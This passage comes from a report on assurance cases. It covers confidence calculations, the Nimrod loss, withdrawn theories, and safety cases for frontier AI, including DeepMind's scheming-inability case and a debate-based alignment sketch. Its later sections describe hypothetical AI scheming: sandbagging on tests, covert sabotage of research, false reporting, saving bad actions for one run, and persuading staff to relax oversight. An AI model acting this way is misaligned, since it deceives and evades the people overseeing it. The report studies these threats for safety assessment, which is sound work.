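A line of support holds only if T is correct and the team did its work properly. The doubt about each line is therefore

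1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0298, or about 3%.

If the assessors treat the lines as independent, they multiply these doubts:

0.0298 × 0.0298 ≈ 0.0009, or about 0.09%.

But if T is wrong, both lines fail together. They also both fail if T is correct and both teams made mistakes. The correct figure is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0201, or about 2%.

The assessors would have understated the doubt by a factor of about 23. (The claim might still be true if both lines fail, but the case would give no reason to believe it.)

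The second campaign reduces the total doubt only from about 3% to about 2%, and a third would make almost no difference. Halving the doubt about T would bring the total to about 1%. The assessors should therefore spend their next month examining the theory, even though another set of successful tests might look more impressive.

Authors can avoid the mistake by stating the claim about T once, as a side-claim of the step that combines the two lines. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula then gives

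(1 − 0.01 × 0.01) × 0.98 ≈ 0.98,

which is the correct confidence.

If the argument needs both lines, the error goes the other way. Adding their doubts counts the doubt about T twice, which gives a safe but wasteful overestimate of about 6% when the correct figure is about 4%.

The list of theories shows when two lines cite the same one. It is harder to see when two theories with different names both cite a third, or both assume that the requirements are right. Assessors who can't tell how much two lines share can calculate the figures for independence and complete overlap, which here are 0.09% and about 3%. If 3% would be acceptable, they don't need to determine how much the lines share.

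For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which uncertain facts affect which others, with probabilities attached. In their example, the software and the test oracle both depend on the same specification, and an incorrect system has a 33% chance of passing its tests. If developers first require evidence that the specification is easy to test, which makes a good oracle more likely, the chance falls to about 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they made up the probabilities, but the exercise is still useful for showing that the weak point was the oracle, which had been assumed correct in the original argument.

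### Whether the numbers deserve trust

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, knew of little evidence that any such technique would give practitioners trustworthy results. Proponents usually presented an example with a plausible answer instead of running a controlled experiment or checking the technique against past cases. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples for many of the 12 techniques they examined and got implausible answers.

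In one test, a method averages confidence in two subclaims, 95% and 50%, to get 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% with no new information. In another test, when confidence that a list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only for arguments they have already judged sound. They would have rejected a hazard list with 0.01% confidence before doing any arithmetic. Even if they had accepted it, multiplying by the confidence in the side-claim would have reduced confidence in safety to 0.009%. They call the splitting example contrived, since each of ten small test campaigns should give less confidence than one large campaign.

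The reply works for absurdly weak claims but less well for moderately weak ones. If 19 of 20 equally important subclaims are at 99% and one is at 70%, the average is 97.6%, and anyone who looks only at that figure will miss the weak subclaim. To find it, assessors have to look at the individual values, which they could have done without averaging.

Bloomfield and Rushby also don't answer the complaint about evidence. They show that their formulas follow from probability theory, but they don't show that assessors who say "98%" are right 98% of the time. This is hard to test because serious failures are rare and most cases differ.

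Practitioners share some of these concerns. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* The interviewees mostly gained confidence from peer review, looking for defeaters and using checklists. They preferred qualitative methods, and some doubted that a nuanced judgment could be "reduced to a number". They also mentioned the extra work that quantitative methods require and the lack of guidance on using them. The interviews show what these 19 people use and trust, but they don't show that peer review gives more accurate answers than calculation.

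Using numbers to overrule an objection can also do harm. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about its O-ring seals in cold weather. It is sensible to use numerical confidence to compare options, such as running another test campaign and examining the theory more closely. The sentencing statement should then give the reasons for the decision in words.

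### Whether reviewers read what a case cites

One fear is that evaluators will accept references without reading them. The best-documented test of this fear is the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* that leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe and all 14 people on board died. His inquiry had published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

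BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extract in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. According to the Nimrod Review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a careful safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

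The Review confirms that reviewers can accept a document without reading it properly. The ministry's team put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and failed to read BAE's reports carefully. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the Review's complaint that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions".

The reports that the ministry's team failed to read carefully were part of the safety case itself and were about this aircraft, not a general method, so external citation was not to blame. If BAE had also explained every method of analysis in them, the team would have had even more to skip. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the Review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, which turned the safety case into a paperwork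 exercise.

That assumption was in effect an unwritten theory that a long record of successful flights shows an aircraft is safe. If it had been cited explicitly, it would have needed an applicability claim, and a reviewer could have asked whether the record showed anything about the fire risk from the air-to-air refuelling system, a later modification. But people who regard the whole exercise as paperwork could have approved that claim without reading it, too.

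The Nimrod case therefore shows that unread documents are a danger, but not whether external theories increase or reduce it, because no similar aircraft had a safety case that cited theories. Evaluators can at least make unread citations easier to detect. A signature doesn't show that the reviewer read the theory, so evaluators can also require the reviewer of each theory to describe, in their own words, its most doubtful condition and how this system meets it. A person who hasn't read the theory will find that hard to do.

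### When specialists revise or refute a theory

Even a thorough review can become outdated if somebody finds a mistake in a theory the case relies on. The owners of all cases that cite that theory then need to know what changed, because most revisions don't justify repeating the whole review.

| What changed in the theory | What the owner of each case should do |
|---|---|
| Only the wording or examples | Record the new version |
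| The theory has a new condition | Check the condition, and reopen the case if the system doesn't meet it or nobody can tell |
| The theory supports a weaker conclusion | Reopen the case if its argument needs the stronger one |
| Somebody has refuted the theory | Treat every step that relies on it as unsupported, and reopen the case |

The research on MC/DC and program structure, for example, amounts to a new condition. Projects that had measured coverage on programs with combined decisions could have kept their conclusions, but those that had split their decisions and checked only the outputs would have needed to review theirs.

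Finding the affected cases is harder than sorting them. A publisher's list of users may be incomplete, because companies often keep their cases confidential. Each company therefore also needs a searchable list of the theories used in its own cases and its suppliers' cases. The search has to cover indirect citations, where a case cites one theory that relies on another. It also has to cover arguments that copy a theory's template, since the copy may no longer mention the theory.

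Once the owner finds a citation, somebody should attach a defeater to the claim that the theory is credible or the claim that it applies. In the method Bloomfield and colleagues describe, that claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim, then become unsupported. If the case instead uses a stored assessment of the theory, somebody has to correct that assessment, or the software will keep showing the claim as supported.

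An unsupported claim may still be true. Knowing that a system is safe if a theory is correct doesn't tell us that the system is unsafe if the theory is wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that inferring this would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The warning also doesn't show how serious the problem is. When two lines of argument support a claim, losing one normally makes the claim unsupported, even if the other would have been enough. People have to judge whether the remaining line is enough and, if so, revise the argument.

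Owners who can't reopen every case at once should start with systems that are in use, could cause serious harm and have no other support for the affected claim. An operator may have to restrict or stop such a system while specialists look for a replacement theory. Delaying approval may be enough for a system still in development.

A company's response to a new threat can fail at any stage. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the example of a claim that a company will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The company has to detect the attack within a day, update the safety case within five days and take the system offline within another day. The estimated chances of success were 48%, 81% and 56%. Since each stage depends on the one before, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the three chances to get about 22%.

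When a theory is withdrawn, the publisher has to issue a warning, the owners of the cases that cite it have to find their citations, and somebody has to act on them. Even if each step has a 90% chance of success, all three succeed only about 73% of the time. Companies can look for weak steps by announcing a fictitious withdrawal and timing how long it takes to identify every affected system.

After a real withdrawal, the evaluators should amend the sentencing statement even if they let the system stay in service, because the old statement's reason for the decision no longer holds.

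## Theories in safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have few theories to cite. They can measure how well a model does on a test, but for most tests no established theory explains what the score implies about the model's behavior in use. Their safety cases still depend on such explanations. In the best-documented example, the argument relied on an unstated theory, which outside reviewers had to reconstruct before they could question it.

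### Why few theories are available

Statistical testing theory works for a reactor's shutdown system because engineers can say what a demand is, what counts as a failure and which demands are likely. According to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, AI applications generally lack a specification of how they should behave, and people can't see how they reach their decisions. Both problems make hazard analysis very difficult and limit what testing can achieve. General-purpose models are even harder to analyse and test, because users can ask them for almost anything and developers can connect them to new tools after testing.

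Unlike pumps and flight computers, AI models can also distort their own test results. A model that detects a test may deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score is then only a lower bound on its ability. Any theory used to infer inability from failed tests therefore applies only if the tests brought out the model's full ability, and developers need evidence that they did.

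The theory a developer needs depends on the argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model can't cause a certain harm, and needs a theory of why a model that fails at harmful tasks in tests would also be unable to do them in use. In a control argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but safeguards prevent it, and needs a theory of how well safeguards work against a capable opponent. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but won't, and needs a theory of how training produces that behavior.

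### A hypothetical theory about cyberattacks

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template for an inability argument about cyber misuse. One of its claims is that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the template supports this claim directly with evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is enough.

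*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* supplies an argument for the claim, with invented details. It relies on two subclaims:

- The developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days.
- A new type of AI-enabled attack won't cause more than $1 billion of harm in seven days.

The evidence for the second subclaim in the example is that no past attack of a new type caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. A substitution step turns this into a claim about future AI-enabled attacks, and the step's side-claim refers to an external theory. The paper suggests that industry committees might standardise such theories, but the example doesn't include one.

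The theory would have to explain why losses stayed below $1 billion. Perhaps skilled attackers were few and worked slowly. AI could change that, and past losses would then be a poor guide to future ones. Or perhaps most victims had good backups, which would limit losses whether a person or an AI wrote the attack. Both explanations fit the historical record, so the record is not enough to determine which is right.

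The record would be weak support even if future attacks resembled past ones. Suppose it contains 50 attacks, all below $1 billion. By the same reasoning as for the shutdown system, the largest share of attacks above $1 billion that is compatible with this record at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058, or about 6%.

That is a long way from "won't".

The two time limits also start at different points. The historical losses are measured from when each attack was detected, but the developer's seven days include up to a day for detection. An attack could do most of its damage before anyone noticed it, and the historical claim wouldn't include that damage. A theory would have to cover the hours before detection, or one of the claims would have to change.

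Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release because nobody can test a model's ability to carry out attacks that nobody has thought of. Under Assurance 2.0, developers must assess the risk of accepting any remaining doubt about the monitoring, but they can't easily estimate the harm from an unknown type of attack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests arguing instead that the surrounding systems are resilient enough to recover. Such an argument could cite theories about backups and recovery, which don't depend on predicting the attack.

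### What 95% confidence would take

The paper's calculation that seven components each need about 99.3% confidence concerns the subclaim about taking the model offline, not the one about past attacks. The seven components are the evidence for each of three stages (detecting the attack, updating the safety case and shutting the model down), a side-claim about each item of evidence, and a side-claim that the stages follow one another without delay. If every component has confidence p, the two methods of combining them give

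7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929 (adding the doubts)

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927 (multiplying the confidences).

The historical subclaim would add at least three more components: the loss figures, their relevance and the theory. With ten components, each would need about 99.5%, which nobody could justify for a theory that doesn't exist yet.

The template is far from this level. In the paper, language models played a panel of experts and estimated how likely each of eight doubts about the template was to hold. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. Repeated runs gave similar figures, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate. According to the paper, further work by developers should remove or reduce most of these doubts.

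### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that conflict with its developer's intentions. It covers "internal deployment", meaning use inside the company.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the case from outside. As they describe it, DeepMind reasons roughly as follows:

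1. Ordinary oversight of employees has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company.
2. A misaligned model under comparable oversight would therefore need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm.
3. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them.
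4. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks either that level of stealth or sufficient situational awareness.
5. It therefore couldn't cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Write H for "the model can cause severe harm", S for the required stealth and A for the required awareness. The argument has the form

H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H,

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The logic is valid, and lacking either ability would be enough. But the evidence that the model lacks an ability is useful only if the first line is true.

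DeepMind supported the fourth point with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests covered skills such as acting covertly and avoiding detection, and DeepMind compared the model's results with those of a few humans. The awareness tests measured whether the model would discover and use facts about its setup. Barrett and colleagues praise the case for its clear structure and praise DeepMind for publishing the tests and some of its doubts.

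### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and wrote down their concerns. They then checked its logic, modeled the system, looked for ways it could cause harm, weighed the evidence and built counterarguments. They contacted DeepMind only to clarify the top claim before they started and to invite comments on a draft.

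The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, and Bloomfield, who co-developed it, helped design the review, so the review is not an independent test of the method. Many of the concerns were already apparent from the first, unstructured reading, especially to the more experienced reviewers. The structured work made these concerns more precise, but the team might have found most of them without it.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. Some of the omissions they list, such as the lack of numerical risk targets, are serious in a deployment case but less surprising in a research paper.

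The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case planned to check whether each external theory it cited suited its context and whether DeepMind had met the conditions for using it. They skipped this step because the case cited none. The review therefore provides no evidence about how well citing theories works for frontier AI. Without a citation, the reviewers had to identify the theory in the first line of the argument themselves, and they named it "Theory 1".

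### Checking the sources for Theory 1

DeepMind cited expert consensus to support its claim that a model needs situational awareness to scheme. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind cited only two sources for this. The first, by Cotra, supports the idea that a model needs some situational awareness to scheme deliberately, but doesn't specify how much. In the second, Ngo and colleagues explain why situational awareness matters for deception, and also discuss ways training can go wrong without any, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its trainers score it.

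DeepMind cited three further sources on what level of awareness matters. The reviewers concluded that these sources treat awareness as a matter of degree and mostly measure it. None establishes that "basic" awareness is the minimum needed for severe harm.

The need for stealth had weaker support. DeepMind labeled the support "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison with the oversight of human employees. The comparison assumes that oversight of employees has worked, that companies will watch AI at least as closely, and that AI resembles humans in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind itself listed reasons to doubt the last two assumptions. For example, models work much faster than people, and companies have a financial incentive to check them less.

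If DeepMind had cited a separate theory of insider sabotage, its specialists would have had to state and defend these assumptions before anyone applied them to Gemini, though citing the theory wouldn't have made the assumptions true.

A developer could also rely on a weaker theory, that severe harm requires at least one of the two abilities:

H → (S ∨ A).

The weaker theory is easier to defend but requires more evidence about the model, because the safety case would have to show that the model lacks both situational awareness and stealth. The reviewers recommend this change because either ability might be enough by itself. A model without situational awareness might find the necessary facts in its instructions, and a model without stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight.

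### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers also looked for cases in which humans under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. They emphasize two:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers give estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

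DeepMind's case doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss is less than half the financial threshold, so it isn't a counterexample by the reviewers' definition, but it shows how quickly an approved change can cause damage.

The CrowdStrike outage is above the threshold if the estimate is roughly right. According to the title of the article the reviewers cite, the outage "could cost" the UK up to £2.3 billion, so the figure is the upper end of a forecast, not a measured loss. But the outage also affected many other countries, so a worldwide total above $1 billion is plausible.

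Both incidents were accidents, so they are limited evidence about scheming. DeepMind's case includes the claim "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind needs this claim only for deliberate harm, though even one accident that caused severe harm would make it literally false. Companies release a huge number of software changes, and very few cause a disaster. Someone who wants to cause one has to find a suitable change in advance and get it past the same checks.

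A saboteur also has advantages, because they can look for the weakest check, try repeatedly and pass off a harmful change as an honest mistake. The accidents show that ordinary checks can miss a dangerous change that nobody is hiding, which makes Theory 1 less believable. They don't show how much stealth deliberate sabotage requires.

The reviewers briefly mention a more relevant third case, that of the French bank Société Générale. In 2008 the bank announced a loss of €4.9 billion after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, made unauthorised trades and concealed them. His conduct was deliberate and the loss was well above $1 billion. But he did use stealth, so the case is not evidence that stealth is unnecessary. The only open question is whether his stealth was at the "top human level".

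DeepMind hadn't defined that level precisely enough to answer. Someone could defend Theory 1 by saying that anyone who escapes detection for long enough must be exceptionally stealthy, but then no case could count against it. Specialists could test the theory by collecting attempts at insider sabotage, including failed ones, and rating, without knowing the outcomes, how well each person hid their actions.

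### From the tests to the deployed system

Even if Theory 1 were true, DeepMind would need another theory to connect its tests to the model's abilities in deployment. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about how Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claims that the model lacked the relevant stealth or awareness in deployment.

Nine of the eleven awareness tests in DeepMind's safety case examined nearly the same ability, so they provided much less evidence than nine independent tests would. DeepMind also tested the model mainly without the memory, tools and detailed instructions that a deployed system may have, which can supply information the model couldn't find alone. The case also leaves unclear whether "internal deployment" means deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

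The reviewers also describe ways to cause harm that need neither ability. For example, an engineer might give a coding assistant too much access and then approve a change that causes widespread outages. This example contradicts DeepMind's top claim that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if misaligned, because that claim isn't limited to scheming. DeepMind could fix this by narrowing the claim. The example isn't evidence against the idea that scheming requires stealth, since it involves no scheming.

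DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors of the tested models within four months. The reviewers point out that developers are trying to improve planning and other useful skills that also make a model better at scheming. Neither the case nor the review supports a conclusion about the abilities of models released in 2026.

### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on theory much more openly. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. Humans may not be able to check such work directly, so the safety case relies on debate training. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human or a simulation of one judges the debate, and the result determines the systems' rewards.

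Buhl and colleagues argue for four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. Systems that play it well give correct answers most of the time.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during use.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The second claim needs the most theory. Buhl and colleagues describe a hypothetical computation, M, that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each line of reasoning. Running M would take far too much computing power, so a debate follows only one line, much as a single game of Go gives evidence about which player is better without covering every possible move. They want a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and separate support for the assumption that M's answers are mostly true.

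Debate with cross-examination has been proved able to answer any question in NEXP, a very large class of problems, even if the judge can do only fairly quick calculations. The proof assumes unlimited computing power and perfect play. Real systems have limited computing power, so a dishonest debater might give an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues hoped that a new form of debate would make such arguments a losing strategy, but its proof was still unpublished when they wrote.

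The table lists what their argument needs.

| What must hold | Support the sketch calls for | State of that support in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Good players exist that need only realistic computing power | A proof | Open questions about the new form of debate |
| Good play gives nearly the same answers as M | A proof | Expected from the new form of debate |
| Training has reached good play | Training records and evidence that the model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn high rewards | No reliable way to get the second kind of evidence |
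| Small errors in probabilities don't change the final answer | Not yet known | None offered |
| Human judges, and the model that simulates them, are accurate enough | Trial debates and tests of the simulation | Probably one of the hardest parts |
| The error rate stays low in use | Evidence that continued training works as designed | Suitable only where a few errors are tolerable |
| The setting tolerates the remaining errors | Analysis of possible attacks and a calculation | Requires separate runs to be unable to coordinate |

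Only the first two rows require proofs, which concern the game and could apply to many models. Most of the other rows are applicability claims because they concern a particular model, its judges or its use. Even flawless proofs would not support the safety of a model whose training had stopped at a poor strategy, and the proofs about WPA2 left the same kind of gap.

Buhl and colleagues attach the proofs to their diagram as evidence. In Assurance 2.0, a proof about the game would fit better in an external theory, because the proof doesn't depend on any particular model. A developer could then cite the theory again for a new model and collect new evidence only for the other rows.

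### How many errors the setting can tolerate

The sketch also uses a mathematical result about continued training. Let ρ be the most harm that a single decision can do, k the delay before retraining and T the number of decisions. If the training objective were perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system would be at most roughly in proportion to ρk√T. If debate leaves a fraction ε′ of answers wrong, the bound becomes roughly

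ρk√T + ρε′T.

Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision:

ρk/√T + ρε′.

The first part shrinks as the system makes more decisions, but the second doesn't. Retraining with the same imperfect objective can't remove errors that the objective doesn't detect. If ε′ is 1%, a million decisions could include 10,000 errors. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each error does as much harm as possible.

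They therefore restrict the agent to a low-stakes setting. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. If effective sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, the developers have to show that the agent is unlikely to take that many in one run.

An average error rate isn't enough to show this. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each of 100 runs, and 1% of them are bad. It could take ten bad actions in every run, or 1,000 in one run and none in the rest. If Z is 50, sabotage fails in the first situation and may succeed in the second. The developers also need evidence about how bad actions cluster, especially since a scheming model might save them for one important task.

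Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Experiments had shown that debate can help judges when the debaters have information the judges lack, but this benefit hadn't carried over to settings where they had little or no such advantage. The sketch is still more useful to specialists than a general assurance that training makes models honest, because it shows them which proof or experiment is missing.

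### What developers and regulators ask for

Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind had committed to safety cases for future systems above certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. A company can commit to writing a safety case without knowing which theories it will cite or whether suitable ones exist.

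The reviewers of DeepMind's case want developers to explain why each test result supports the claim it is used for, how far the result applies to real use, and which changes to the model or its use would invalidate the case. These explanations would be good starting points for theories that several developers could share.

Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn safety arguments for frontier AI into hard standards, because they think safety cases should adapt to the system and its context. They would probably object to making external theories into fixed rules for the same reason. A theory with an explicit applicability claim allows for this adaptation, as long as regulators examine the claim.

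One criticism of safety cases for frontier AI is that they concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. Aircraft safety depends on careful engineering decisions throughout development as well as on flight tests. A comparable safety case for AI would also cover decisions about training data, model design and the developer's organisation. It would need more theories to explain how each decision affects the finished model's behaviour.

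In 2023, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) helped fund a trial in which Adelard wrote example safety, security and environment cases for AI systems. In 2024, ONR published a paper on AI with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators. Adelard's 2026 report for ONR covers AI in nuclear operations, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, not the training of frontier models.

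Adelard mostly assumes that an AI component stops learning before anyone uses it. If it kept learning, its developers would have to show that every possible change in its behavior was safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases. Buhl and colleagues depend on continued training to keep their agent honest. The two positions are compatible because Buhl and colleagues accept some errors in an isolated setting. Before using their approach, a nuclear operator would first have to show that the plant could tolerate similar errors.

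Adelard recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component, and relying on the rest of the system where it can make up for the component's unreliability. Engineers understand safeguards outside the model, such as network isolation, access control and independent shutdown systems, much better than what a language model will do. A developer could already cite theories about these safeguards and claim less about the model, but would still have to show that the safeguards work against the particular model they contain.
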